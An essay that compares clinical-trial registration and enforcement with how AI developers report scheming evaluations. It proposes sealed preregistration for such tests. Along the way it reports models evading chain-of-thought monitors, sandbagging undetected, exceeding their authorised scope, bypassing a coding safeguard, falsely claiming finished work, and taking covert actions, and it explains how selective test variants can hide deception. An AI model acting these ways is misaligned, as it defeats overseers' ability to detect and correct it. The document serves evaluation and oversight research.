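Companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and other non-government sponsors, after adjusting for the trial's phase and location, the number of trials the sponsor had registered and other features. Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest rate of on-time reporting, at 31.4%. Sponsors with many registered trials reported far more often than those with few, perhaps because they had staff who did this routinely.

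The deadline did influence behaviour. Submissions rose sharply as it approached, especially from companies. But among trials that missed the deadline, those sponsored by companies were more likely to stay unreported. This would make sense if many sponsors take a legal deadline seriously but face few consequences for missing it.

Europe had a similar record. *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* (Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues, 2018) examined 7,274 trials that the European Commission required to post results within 12 months, and found that 49.5% had complied.

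Results missing from a trial registry may have been reported elsewhere. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, published in December 2025, followed 1,091 trials that reached their primary completion date between 2014 and 2017. Only 46% had a summary of results in the registry, but researchers had reported results for 81% somewhere, including in journals, within five years. Most of these trials ended before the 2016 regulation applied, and only 64% had been in the registry from the start. Searching only the registry or only journals would understate how much researchers disclosed, because some results appeared in just one of them.

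### Fines that the FDA did not collect

The FDA can fine a sponsor up to $10,000 a day for each trial, adjusted for inflation, which made the limit $12,103 by the time of the *Lancet* study. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have brought in more than $4 billion by September 2019. They found no public record of the FDA enforcing any part of the regulation. An official had told them in May 2018 that the agency's goal was "voluntary compliance" and it concentrated on riskier trials, trials important to public health, and sponsors with a history of breaking the rules.

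The FDA starts with a preliminary notice. If the sponsor still doesn't post results, the FDA can issue a formal notice of noncompliance, which gives the sponsor 30 days before the agency may seek a fine. An injunction or a criminal prosecution could follow, according to BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public*. The FDA rarely goes beyond a preliminary notice. Fierce Biotech's *FDA urges clinical trial sponsors to report the results of their studies* counted 232 preliminary notices in 13 years and, by April 2026, eight notices of noncompliance since the first in 2021.

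That first notice went to Acceleron Pharma, over a trial of a cancer drug that the company had abandoned. Acceleron had published the results in a paywalled journal in 2019 but added them to the registry only after the FDA threatened to fine it. In 2022 the FDA wrote to Ocugen, whose trial of a dry-eye drug had missed its main goals, and the company submitted its data within the 30 days. TechTarget's *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results* describes both cases and reports that by April 2026 the FDA had not collected a fine from any sponsor.

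Two cases are few, but they suggest that threatening an individual company with a fine works. Such threats are rare, however, and a sponsor that does receive a notice can still avoid the fine by posting results within 30 days. Sponsors therefore have little to lose by waiting.

In February 2020 a federal court widened the duty to post trial results. The government had held that a sponsor need not post results for a trial completed before 18 January 2017 if the FDA approved the product only after the trial ended. Charles Seife, a journalism professor, and Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, sued the Department of Health and Human Services, and the court ruled in *Seife v. HHS* that the 2007 law did require those results. The ruling applied to trials from 2007 onwards, so results from many old trials became overdue at once. It did not cover drugs that never won approval.

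In 2026 the FDA's own review found that 29.6% of the studies very probably required by law to report results had none in the registry. On 30 March the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for over 3,000 trials, again asking for voluntary compliance. When it announced the reminders two weeks later, it said that companies and researchers often fail to disclose negative results. Marty Makary, the commissioner behind the campaign, has since left the agency, as Foley's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* notes.

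*FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs* (Russo, 2026) reported on 25 November that the FDA had written to Duchesnay and Addex in October. The agency has now sent at least ten such letters in about five years, while thousands of trials are overdue.

Results from studies of new drugs are also slow to appear. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) catalogued 6,763 studies linked to drugs that the FDA approved between 2016 and 2024 and found that results took more than a year to be posted, on average. Some of that delay may have been lawful, since sponsors of unapproved drugs can certify for a later deadline.

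The FDA has had an easier time disclosing documents it already holds, because it needs neither fines nor companies' cooperation to do so. In July 2025 it published more than 200 letters telling companies why it would not approve a drug. BioSpace reports that, according to analysts, companies have since become more forthcoming about the agency's decisions because anyone can now compare their accounts with the letters.

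### Counting from outside

DeVito and colleagues built a public website that lists each overdue trial, names its sponsor and ranks sponsors by their record. According to the page, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, they did so because the FDA was not tracking compliance in public. The page also compares the fines the government could have imposed with those it has claimed. Oxford's Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science now runs the site and was still updating the data in November 2026.

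The 2016 regulation made this possible by tying the legal duty to specific registry fields, such as a trial's phase and location, so a program can determine from them whether results are due. Earlier researchers had no such fields. One team in 2012 found that 22% of trials had reported, and another in 2015 found 13.4% on time, but both included trials that the law did not cover. The law also makes each sponsor responsible for the accuracy of its own entry, so a sponsor that looks late because of an outdated date cannot use that as an excuse.

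Because of commercial secrecy, the registry still does not publish whether a trial is part of an application for permission to test a drug on people, which sometimes determines whether the law applies. DeVito and colleagues left out trials for which it did, to avoid wrongly accusing a sponsor.

A tracker that counts only legal violations can also miss most trials with unreported results. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* used a broader tool to find every completed trial without results, whether or not the sponsor had a legal duty to post them. In October 2020 it found 1,468 such trials. Only four of them broke US law according to the legal tracker, which did not yet take account of *Seife v. HHS*.

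It is doubtful whether naming sponsors made them report. DeVito and colleagues measured compliance every month from March 2018 to September 2019, and for most of that time the share of trials reported on time stayed flat. In 2026 the FDA's figure for missing results was 29.6%, compared with 36.2% in the *Lancet* study. That could be a modest improvement, but the two counts used different methods, and the FDA sent its first notices of noncompliance between them. There is no comparison group of unnamed sponsors, so the effect of the tracker alone is unknown. It did give critics such as Turner and colleagues a figure to use, and they cited it in 2022 when they complained that more than $5 billion in possible fines remained uncollected.

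### Registration without checking

Sceptics argue that registration changes little unless somebody compares the plan with the report, and they can cite evidence from outside medicine. PLOS Blogs' *Study Preregistration and Avoiding the Methods Fetish/Demonization Trap* describes a 2024 workshop at the Royal Society in London where researchers debated this. One study that came up, by Aline Claesen and colleagues, examined the first 27 studies to earn a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. Only three had either kept to their plans or reported every departure from them. Fourteen included unplanned analyses, and only three of those disclosed it. Some of the departures were minor, and others were open to dispute.

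Abel Brodeur and colleagues looked for signs of p-hacking, trying different analyses until one gives a significant result, in randomised trials in economics. Preregistered trials showed as many signs of it as unregistered ones, but trials with a full analysis plan written in advance seemed to show fewer. The desvenlafaxine article shows why the plan matters, since a sponsor can keep the same main outcome and still change the result by handling missing patient data differently.

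Even in medicine, where the records exist, many people who could use them do not. At the same workshop, Nicholas DeVito said that registry entries were often inadequate. In the worst example he gave, from anaesthesiology, only 12% of systematic reviews, which collect all the trials on a question, had searched a registry.

The evidence supports the sceptics more on outcomes than on missing trials. Naming a main outcome in advance probably restrained the heart researchers, whose funder followed their trials closely, but it did much less in journals whose editors left the checking to readers. A registry entry is useful even if it contains little, because it shows that a trial took place. Without the entries, DeVito and colleagues could not have counted overdue results, and the FDA would not have known whom to remind. The deadline made a missing result a breach of the law from a known date, and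 many sponsors met the deadline without any realistic fear of a fine.

That benefit depends on nearly everyone registering. According to the PLOS Blogs account, trial registries let outsiders hold a whole field to account because registration is close to universal in medicine. Where only some researchers register, a missing entry could mean an unregistered study or no study at all. If a few AI developers voluntarily registered their scheming evaluations, readers could not tell whether the others had run unregistered evaluations or none.

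## How developers report scheming evaluations now

AI has no counterpart to ClinicalTrials.gov. Outsiders usually learn about a scheming evaluation from the system card a developer publishes with a new model, or from the shorter summaries that accompany the card. The releases of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 show what these documents contain.

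### Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's broadest alignment test is an automated behavioural audit, which puts the model through thousands of simulated scenarios. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 got the best scores of any model to date. Anthropic had added longer tasks, scenarios modelled on real incidents, and impossible tasks, which give a model a reason to cheat or to claim success falsely. Anthropic acknowledges that the testing still has limits.

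A best score shows how Opus 5.5 ranks against other models, but not how often it deceived anyone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 rates the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" and refers readers to the company's *Risk Report* (2026) from the month before. The *Risk Report* bases its case on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the skill to misbehave unnoticed. Another is that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and the company's alignment tests are one of several supports for this claim. Anthropic lists as one limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

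The scheming tests are therefore only part of the reason for the word "low", and readers need both documents to judge how large a part. Anthropic updated the same argument in November for Claude Mythos 5.2 by listing what had changed. The blogger thezvi reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the new model had stronger covert capabilities and that some of the supporting claims had weakened, but that Anthropic kept its conclusion because it thought the case had more support than it needed. thezvi tentatively agreed, but worried that a company that reviews only the latest small change can keep defending an argument long after it should have dropped it.

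Anthropic's launch post names two outside organisations that tested Opus 5.5 before release, Frontier Design and METR. METR (2026) reports that it studied whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic and did not try to assess the model's alignment. METR worked unpaid, with 10 business days of access and five tasks. METR drafted its summary of the work, Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version.

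Outside evaluators do not always test the model that the public gets. For Mythos 5.2, METR received an early version that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. METR called that version "Model 3 Early". A drug registry would have required the record to list this former name.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its main figure comes from a simulation using more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as Sol. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* cites further results from the full system card. Astra never tried to get around a Codex safeguard called Auto-Review, whereas Sol did so 5% of the time, and Astra less often presented made-up work as finished.

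On its launch page, OpenAI also reports a new test based on the Hugging Face break-in. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%.

The passage does not give the number of cases. If there were 50, a true violation rate of nearly 6% would still produce no violations about one time in 20. With 1,000 cases, the same would be true of a rate of 0.3%. Sol ran without production safeguards, the extra protections that OpenAI adds when customers use a model, but it is unclear from the passage whether Astra did too. If Astra had them, some of the improvement could be due to the safeguards rather than the model.

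OpenAI also reported unfavourable results. Astra's monitorability has fallen, so a monitor reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, is less likely to catch misbehaviour. Astra has more control over this reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

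These tests measured what Astra can do when instructed, and OpenAI stresses that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. But the findings make the good results harder to interpret. If the flags in the Codex simulation came partly from reading the model's reasoning, they could have dropped by half because Astra misbehaved less or because it left less evidence. The overview does not give enough detail to distinguish these explanations.

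### Answers to the five questions

The two accounts compare as follows:

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Audit in simulated scenarios, with added impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents | New alignment tests, a simulation using internal coding tasks, and attempts to evade monitors |
| Amount of testing | Thousands of scenarios | More than 54,000 tasks in the simulation; the overview gives no run counts for deception or sabotage tests |
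| Model version | Product name | Product name |
| Discarded tests | No public register to check against | None mentioned in the overview, and no public register |
| Outside evaluators | Frontier Design and METR; METR did not assess alignment | External testers for jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards); the overview names none for alignment |

Outsiders know only about the tests that the companies described, so they cannot check whether the published results are complete.

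It is also hard to tell what would have counted as a bad result. OpenAI's overview mentions an alignment evaluation that can block internal use of a model, a stronger commitment than testing just before release, but does not give the pass mark. thezvi has the same complaint about the biological and cyber tests for Mythos 5.2, and asks what results would have changed Anthropic's mind.

A numerical threshold does not by itself settle whether a developer has reached it. Anthropic's policy on AI research sets a threshold at roughly a doubling of the pace of progress. thezvi cites an estimate of 1.88 times for Mythos 5.2, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.62 to 2.28. In its card, Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the threshold. One day after the release, Anthropic updated its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, and acknowledged that it had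 met the threshold based on what it expects from future models. This is not a scheming test, but the same could happen with a deception rate close to a limit.

Independent researchers could check some of the claims by testing the released models. They could not easily repeat the 48% result for Sol, because ordinary customers get the model with its safeguards on and OpenAI's Codex tasks are internal. Outside evaluators also have unpublished tests. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 drew partly on preliminary results from several evaluations that METR had not released.

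Both companies published results that make their models look worse, such as those on Astra's monitorability. Anthropic also reported that Opus 5.5, tested as an agent without its production safeguards, refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models the company compared. If either company had left out such a result, few people could have noticed.

### The anti-scheming study of 2025

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published a fuller account of a scheming evaluation, in a study of whether training can make models scheme less. They measured covert actions, in which a model does something it shouldn't and hides it. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes the training method, deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to consult written principles before it acts, including taking no covert actions and not deceiving anyone.

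After this training, the rate of covert actions fell about thirtyfold in two OpenAI models, from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. Some rare but serious failures remained.

The researchers also warned that the models had become better at recognising when they were being evaluated, which could account for some of the fall. Suppose that o3 never recognised a test before the training, and that afterwards it behaved perfectly whenever it recognised one. Recognition alone would then explain the fall from 13% to 0.4% only if the model recognised roughly 97% of the tests. That seems a lot, so the training probably did reduce covert actions. But if the model recognised 80% of the tests, the 0.4% overall would mean a 2% rate in the tests it failed to recognise, and the real improvement would be about 6 times instead of 30.

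Later work by UK AISI and by Knecht and colleagues has not settled how much models' recognition of tests distorts such results. OpenAI's system card for Astra discusses how evaluation awareness limits the company's alignment tests. It also discusses how the tests relate to the model's training, which matters because a model trained on similar scenarios may do well on the tests without behaving better elsewhere.

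Another weakness of the 2025 study was that it relied on models revealing their reasoning in the chain of thought. This weakness has grown, because Astra's chain of thought reveals less than Sol's did. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model that do not depend on reading its chain of thought.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

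Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases. Whether or not the two models took the same test, developers evidently can't infer much about one version from a clean result for the previous one. It would help other developers to know what changed and how often GPT-6.1 exceeded its permissions, since "not reliably" could mean that it did so in 2% of runs or in 40%.

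An unfavourable trial of a drug that never reaches the market would leave a better record than GPT-6.1 did. American law normally requires the company to register a phase 3 trial soon after it begins and to post the results by a deadline, even if it abandons the drug. Sponsors often miss that deadline, as Acceleron did with its abandoned cancer drug, but the registry entry still shows that a result is missing. GPT-6.1 had no public entry, and the news came out through journalists.

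The comparison also favours disclosure because a company that drops a drug stops giving it to patients, while a developer that cancels a model's public release can still use the model internally. There, a tendency to exceed its permissions could do damage. OpenAI deserves credit for holding back a model that did badly, and companies might look less hard for problems if every bad result made headlines. These points are a stronger argument for publishing results carefully than for leaving the public to rely on leaks.

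Anthropic's August Risk Report includes notes on the coverage of unreleased models and refers to one of the models it assesses only as "Model 2". A label like this lets readers follow a model across documents without the company announcing a product, but Anthropic still decides which models to include.

### How a clean result can come from choosing

Developers can make a model look better than it is without reporting anything false. Suppose a model deceives its user in 5% of runs, and the developer runs a test 50 times. The chance of seeing no deception at all is

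0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077, or 7.7%.

Now suppose the developer writes ten versions of the prompt and runs each one 50 times. If the true rate is 5% for all of them and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one version shows no deception is

1 − (1 − 0.077)¹⁰ ≈ 0.55, or 55%.

The developer is more likely than not to have a result with no deceptions to publish. Over all 500 runs, it should expect about 25 deceptions, and the chance of seeing none is less than one in 100 billion. Publishing the results of all ten versions would therefore almost always expose the problem.

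Giving the number of runs only partly solves this, because the reader also needs to know how many versions of the test there were. If "0 out of 50" comes from a single planned test, the true rate might be as high as about 6%. If it is the best of ten versions of the test, the true rate could be about 10%, because even at that rate at least one of the ten would come out clean about one time in 20.

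Developers can skew their results without being dishonest. A team may rewrite a prompt several times because the scenario looks artificial or the simulated tools break, and then keep the version that seems to work. If the early versions produced some deception and the last one did not, the team can easily believe that the early ones were faulty. But the versions will also differ in how much incentive they give the model to scheme. If they differ as much as the prompts in the SchemeArena experiments, choosing among them can change the result far more than chance would.

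In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, which covered social bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal of harmless requests, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Across 60,112 scored evaluations, the experiment compared asking a model directly with using three scaffolds, which are software that makes the model reason in steps, consult other copies of itself or split up a task.

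A language model scored the answers in the main analysis. Gringras then checked how the findings would have changed if a simpler program had searched the same answers for keywords to decide whether a model had refused. The keyword method would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. If a paper reported only one method, readers couldn't tell that its findings depended on how the answers were scored.

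Gringras also found that multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions produced safety scores about 5 to 20 percentage points apart on some benchmarks. On the sycophancy questions, the open-ended version scored 19.6 points higher. The two formats were scored differently, so these gaps reflect both the question format and the scoring method, not a change in the model.

Averages can hide even larger differences. The map-reduce scaffold divides a question among several copies of a model and combines their answers. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points worse on sycophancy, while Llama 4 scored 18.8 points better. A company could truthfully report whichever set-up gave its own model the better result.

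Gringras did not test scheming evaluations, so these figures cannot be applied to them. But there is reason to expect similar problems, because scheming is harder to score than a multiple-choice answer, as UK AISI's reviewers found when they overruled their automatic grader. One weakness of Gringras's study is that Claude Opus 4.6 helped build the software that tested it and the other models. Gringras discloses this, reports that the map-reduce result holds without Opus, and has released the code so others can repeat the work.

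Some companies have reported results selectively in tests of general ability. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that some tested multiple variants of a model to do well on particular benchmarks, and that others compared their models with competitors' outdated scores. It warns that the same could happen with safety tests.

### What the STREAM standard would require

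STREAM, a Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports, is an attempt to specify what developers should disclose. McCaslin and colleagues developed it after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The first version covers benchmarks that measure whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It includes a three-page template for developers, and outsiders can use the standard to score published reports. Scores reflect how well a company reports a test, not whether the test was good.

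McCaslin and colleagues think that it would be fairly easy to extend the standard to cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. They do not mention scheming, but most of the checklist would apply. For OpenAI's scope test, on which Astra scored 0%, it would mean the following:

| STREAM asks for | For the scope test, OpenAI would have to state |
|---|---|
| Results that would "rule in" or "rule out" a concern | The rate of violations that would count as a failure |
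| An example item and response | One of the tasks, with what the model did |
| The number of items and the scoring method | How many tasks there were, and what counted as going beyond the target |
| Details of any automated grader | Which model graded the runs, and whether anyone compared its verdicts with those of people |
| The exact model version and active safeguards | Which version of Astra took the test, and whether it had the safeguards that Sol lacked |
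| The number of runs and a measure of uncertainty | How many runs lie behind the 0%, and how high the true rate could be |
| Results under alternative conditions | What happened with other prompts or scaffolds |
| Conditions that would falsify the conclusion | What evidence would show that Astra does not stay in scope, and whether OpenAI preregistered this |
| Time allowed for interpretation, and notable disagreements | How long staff had to study the results before release, and whether any of them objected |

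Some STREAM items would need adapting for scheming evaluations. One covers how people perform on the same test, which makes sense for a biology exam but not for a test of whether a model hides its aims. The developer can explain why a human comparison does not fit and offer another, such as the previous model, as OpenAI did with Sol. STREAM also has no item on evaluation awareness, because a model's knowledge of biology does not usually depend on whether it thinks someone is watching. A version for scheming would need to cover how often the model recognised the test and how the developer measured that.

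Publishing examples from scheming tests also carries a risk, because later models may recognise the scenarios if they end up in training text. STREAM has a procedure for sensitive details, designed with weapons in mind. The developer leaves the details out of the public report, gives them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publishes a statement from that body. METR played a similar role when it reviewed the unredacted sabotage report on Opus 4.6.

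A complete STREAM report could still support a weak conclusion. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that developers should also list the assumptions that connect their tests to their safety claims, and have outside experts review the reasons for each. One assumption is that the test brings out everything the model can do. Astra can underperform without being detected, which makes that assumption harder to defend. Another is that the test is a good proxy for the real danger. For scheming, this means assuming that a model that behaves well in a simulation will also behave well when the stakes are real. Barnett and Thiergart would have regulators halt development if a company cannot justify its assumptions. They say nobody can currently justify many of them, so in practice the rule could stop most development of advanced models. Publishing the list would be useful even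 without a halt, because readers could see which assumption a new finding undermines.

Like CONSORT, the guideline for drug trials that McCaslin and colleagues cite as a model, STREAM does little unless someone checks the reports. Its checklist also has no item for listing evaluations that a developer ran but left out. It does have an item on whether the developer preregistered the conditions that would prove its conclusions wrong, but readers can check a "yes" only if someone outside the company holds a dated copy of the preregistration.

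## Registering a scheming evaluation before it is run

Few AI researchers preregister their experiments. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, hosted workshops on preregistration in 2020 and 2021, but Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, reported that AI research venues did not require it and argued that they should. Several researchers have since tried preregistration or drawn up templates for it, which gives a rough idea of how it would work for scheming evaluations.

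### What researchers have tried

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, worked on a problem much like that of the developer with ten versions of a test. A researcher who uses a language model to label data can try one prompt after another until the labels support the desired conclusion. Ordinary preregistration can't prevent this, because the model is already available and nobody can tell whether the researcher tried it before registering. They propose registering the full plan, along with a rule for which future models qualify, and then running it on the first qualifying model that comes out. Because that model does not exist when the plan is registered, the researcher cannot have tuned the prompt to it.

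Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model judged whether a person or an AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the other, it compared two days of a person's food diary and picked the day with fewer calories. The later day had fewer calories about half the time. They tried 11 set-ups that differed in wording, examples and settings. They counted a result as misleading if the model attributed at least 3% of the reviews to AI, or picked the later day at least 53% of the time.

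The researchers registered their plan on 25 March 2026, and xAI's Grok 4.20 came out six days later. Of the seven set-ups that had given misleading results on the previous model, only one did so on Grok 4.20. Across all 20 models in the study, misleading results disappeared on the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the food diaries.

The food diaries mostly show that luck doesn't repeat, and are weaker evidence about prompts that someone has deliberately tuned. A model that guessed at random would pick the later day at least 53 times out of 100 in about 31% of set-ups, and a result due to such luck would disappear on the next model about 69% of the time. Thomas and colleagues found that 73% disappeared. They acknowledge that a result would need 59 out of 100 to be statistically significant, and only two results in their table reached that. The food diaries are still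 useful here, because a developer that publishes the cleanest of ten versions of a test is also relying on luck.

AI companies could not use this method unchanged. Release dates are public, so anyone can check that Thomas and colleagues registered before they could have used Grok 4.20. But a developer has its own models long before release, and outsiders don't know when it first ran them. The method suits outside evaluators better. Apollo Research, for example, could finalize a test using current models, register it, and run it on the next model that a company lets it examine.

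Registration also helps when researchers depart from their plan, as long as they disclose it. Gringras (2026), in *IatroBench*, tested whether six models withhold medical information from patients that they give to doctors. Before the main data collection, Gringras deposited the plan with the Open Science Framework (OSF), a public registry. An appendix to the paper sets each planned analysis beside what Gringras actually did, and some of the differences are substantial:

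- The plan excluded data from pilot runs, but 540 of the 785 scores in the main analysis came from a pilot.
- The plan had a grader, Claude Opus 4.6, score every response in the main run, but it scored only 245 of 3,600.
- The plan gave the models no system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's question), but Gringras added a generic one.
- Gringras planned to revise the grader's instructions if doctors disagreed with it too often, but did not run that check.

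One table shows readers that most of the scores come from data the plan had excluded, so they can discount the findings accordingly. The COMPare team had to search for such changes in drug trials because researchers had not disclosed them. Gringras also reported the failure of a registered prediction that models with more safety training would withhold more from patients. The correlation was close to zero, although five models are too few to settle the matter.

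*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how much freedom researchers have when they don't register a plan in advance. Vaccaro tested nine models for anchoring, the tendency of a number seen earlier to pull later estimates towards it. She used 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and rule for excluding odd answers. Some combinations showed a stronger effect than is typical in people, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. A researcher could have published any of these conclusions by reporting only the combinations that supported it.

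Vaccaro's template for registering such experiments requires researchers to specify the exact model version and prompts, the settings, the grader's version and instructions, and the rules for discarding responses and interpreting the result. They must also disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, and state that data collection has not begun. She recommends that conferences and journals ask authors who did not preregister to explain why, and that funding agencies consider requiring preregistration, as the US government does for clinical trials. These measures would mainly affect university researchers, because a company that funds its own tests and publishes them on its own website needs neither a journal nor a grant.

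An earlier forum post, *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, suggested a registry for safety research, linked to a journal that would promise to publish the results whatever they were. Its author ended up doubting the idea because the registry would miss private work, researchers would have to spend time writing up failures, and readers learn little from a failed experiment unless they trust the competence of whoever ran it. The author preferred cheaper measures, such as small grants for writing up negative results.

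These are good objections to a database meant to save researchers from repeating each other's failures, but they matter less for a registry meant to expose unreported tests. If a company bases a decision on a badly designed test, outsiders have more reason to know about the test.

### A registry entry for one test

Suppose a developer wants to test, as UK AISI did, whether a new model would sabotage safety research if it worked unsupervised. The invented entry below combines fields from the drug registry and Vaccaro's template.

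| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | M7, as of 2 November, with a fingerprint of its weights (the numbers that make up the model); earlier name M6b; production safeguards off |
| Scenario family | Simulated research tasks in a coding assistant, where good work would lead to the model's retraining or replacement; an outside evaluator wrote the scenarios, and their text is sealed |
| Number of runs | 1,000 scenarios, one run each; repeats only after a software crash, with every crash reported |
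| Grader | A named model with fixed instructions, first tested on 300 transcripts with planted sabotage; two people read every run it flags, plus 100 that it does not flag |
| Main outcome | The number of runs in which M7 covertly weakens the work, as judged by either reader |
| Threshold and decision | Two or more cases: a person must approve every change M7 makes to safety research. One or none: M7 may work unsupervised |
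| Other outcomes | How often M7 mentions being in a test, and the main outcome with and without those runs |
| Development history | 12 drafts of the instructions, tried on two older models; no runs on M7 |
| Results due | 30 days after the last run, or before M7 starts unsupervised work if that is sooner; due even if the developer abandons M7 |

The threshold is meaningful only if the number of runs is also specified. With 1,000 runs, a model that sabotages one task in 200 would pass about 4% of the time. A model that does so once in 1,000 tasks would fail about 26% of the time, so the developer risks an unlucky result. Requiring no cases in 600 runs sounds stricter, but it would pass the worse model about as often and fail the better one 45% of the time. Developers can easily do more runs because, as Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams point out, most AI experiments don't depend on recruiting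 volunteers. These calculations assume independent runs. If the 1,000 scenarios were light rewordings of ten originals, they would give much less information.

Grader errors could invalidate the test. Even if the two readers find no sabotage in the 100 unflagged runs, the grader could still be missing it in about 3% of unflagged runs. That would be around 30 cases, and two are enough to fail the model. The planted transcripts are a better check. If the grader catches all 300, it probably misses less than 1% of such cases, though a model's own sabotage may be harder to spot than sabotage written by testers.

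Drug registries have no field for what a company will do with the result. A scheming registry should have one, because otherwise the developer can decide afterwards that a bad result was not bad enough to matter. thezvi complained that nobody knew what result from Anthropic's tests would have changed the company's mind, and this field would make that complaint easy to answer. The example threshold may be too lax, but readers could say so before the results arrived.

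The deadline for reporting results also has to be much shorter than the year that American law allows for drug trials. Between late September 2025 and late May 2026, Anthropic alone released six of the models that Thomas and colleagues tested. Results reported after a year would usually describe a model that the company had already replaced.

### Sealed registration

Publishing the scenarios could help later models recognise them, and a developer could train a model to behave well on exactly those tasks. The scenarios and the grader's instructions need protection, but most of the entry can be public without this risk. Knowing that the test had 1,000 runs, for example, would be of little use to a future model.

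One way to protect them is to publish a cryptographic hash, a short string that a program computes from a text. The same text always gives the same string, changing a single comma gives a different one, and in practice nobody can recover the text from the string. The developer publishes the string on the day it registers and releases the text later, so that anyone can run the program on the text and check that the strings match.

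Cryptographers call this kind of promise a commitment. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), a commitment must reveal nothing about the text (hiding) and must prevent anyone from later opening it to show a different text (binding). It can therefore show that someone had written a plan before a certain event without revealing the plan.

A plain fingerprint does not hide a short text well. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposed publishing test questions on dangerous subjects with only the fingerprints of the correct answers, and examined the risk of rainbow-table attacks, which use fingerprints computed in advance for many likely answers. Someone could similarly uncover a sealed threshold by fingerprinting every percentage from 0 to 100. The usual remedy is to mix in a random value. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) writes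 this as com ← Commit(m; ρ), where m is the text, ρ is the random value and com is the string to publish. The developer keeps ρ secret until it opens the seal, so an attacker cannot check guesses against the published string before then.

Sealing makes it easier to hide a plan that turned out badly. The developer could refuse to open it, or claim to have lost the file. It could also seal ten plans and open only the one that suited the result. Thomas and colleagues consider the same objection to ordinary preregistration, where a researcher could file many private plans. They reply that the platform AsPredicted blocks near-duplicates and that OSF makes every plan public after an embargo. A registry that holds only fingerprints cannot block near-duplicates, because two nearly identical plans produce unrelated strings.

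A custodian with its own copy of the text solves most of this, because it can spot duplicates and open a plan when the developer won't. But the custodian could leak the scenarios or be hacked. It makes sense to use both methods, since the fingerprint lets the public check that neither the custodian nor the developer has altered the plan, and the custodian ensures that somebody can open it. The public entry should also carry a serial number and an opening date, so that the public can see when a plan hasn't been opened.

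The scenarios are of little use for later tests once their text is public. The custodian could keep them sealed while a developer still uses them, and confirm in the meantime that the developer followed the plan. The public would then have to take the custodian's word for longer.

Sealing also can't stop a model from working out that it is in a test. In UK AISI's sabotage scenarios, the high stakes made it clear that the situation was a test, and they would have done so even if the scenarios had been kept secret. The entry can only require the developer to measure how often a model recognizes the test.

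### Running the test first

The most serious obstacle is that a developer can run a test privately, look at the result and then register the test as if it were new. This isn't easy with a drug trial, which has many outside witnesses, but a scheming test may have none. A sealed plan doesn't help, because its fingerprint shows only when the plan existed, not when the runs took place.

Vaccaro argues that AI experiments need a written plan more because they are cheap, since researchers can search through far more variants. Some economists conclude that preregistering them is pointless, and she quotes John Horton and colleagues, who doubt its benefit when an experiment costs "$1 and 30 seconds". She concedes that dishonest researchers can lie about what they ran beforehand, but argues that a written statement makes lying riskier. That argument seems stronger for a company than for a lone researcher,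 because more employees would know that the statement was false. The development history she requires also helps honest teams, who may have tried a scenario on the new model only to check that the software worked.

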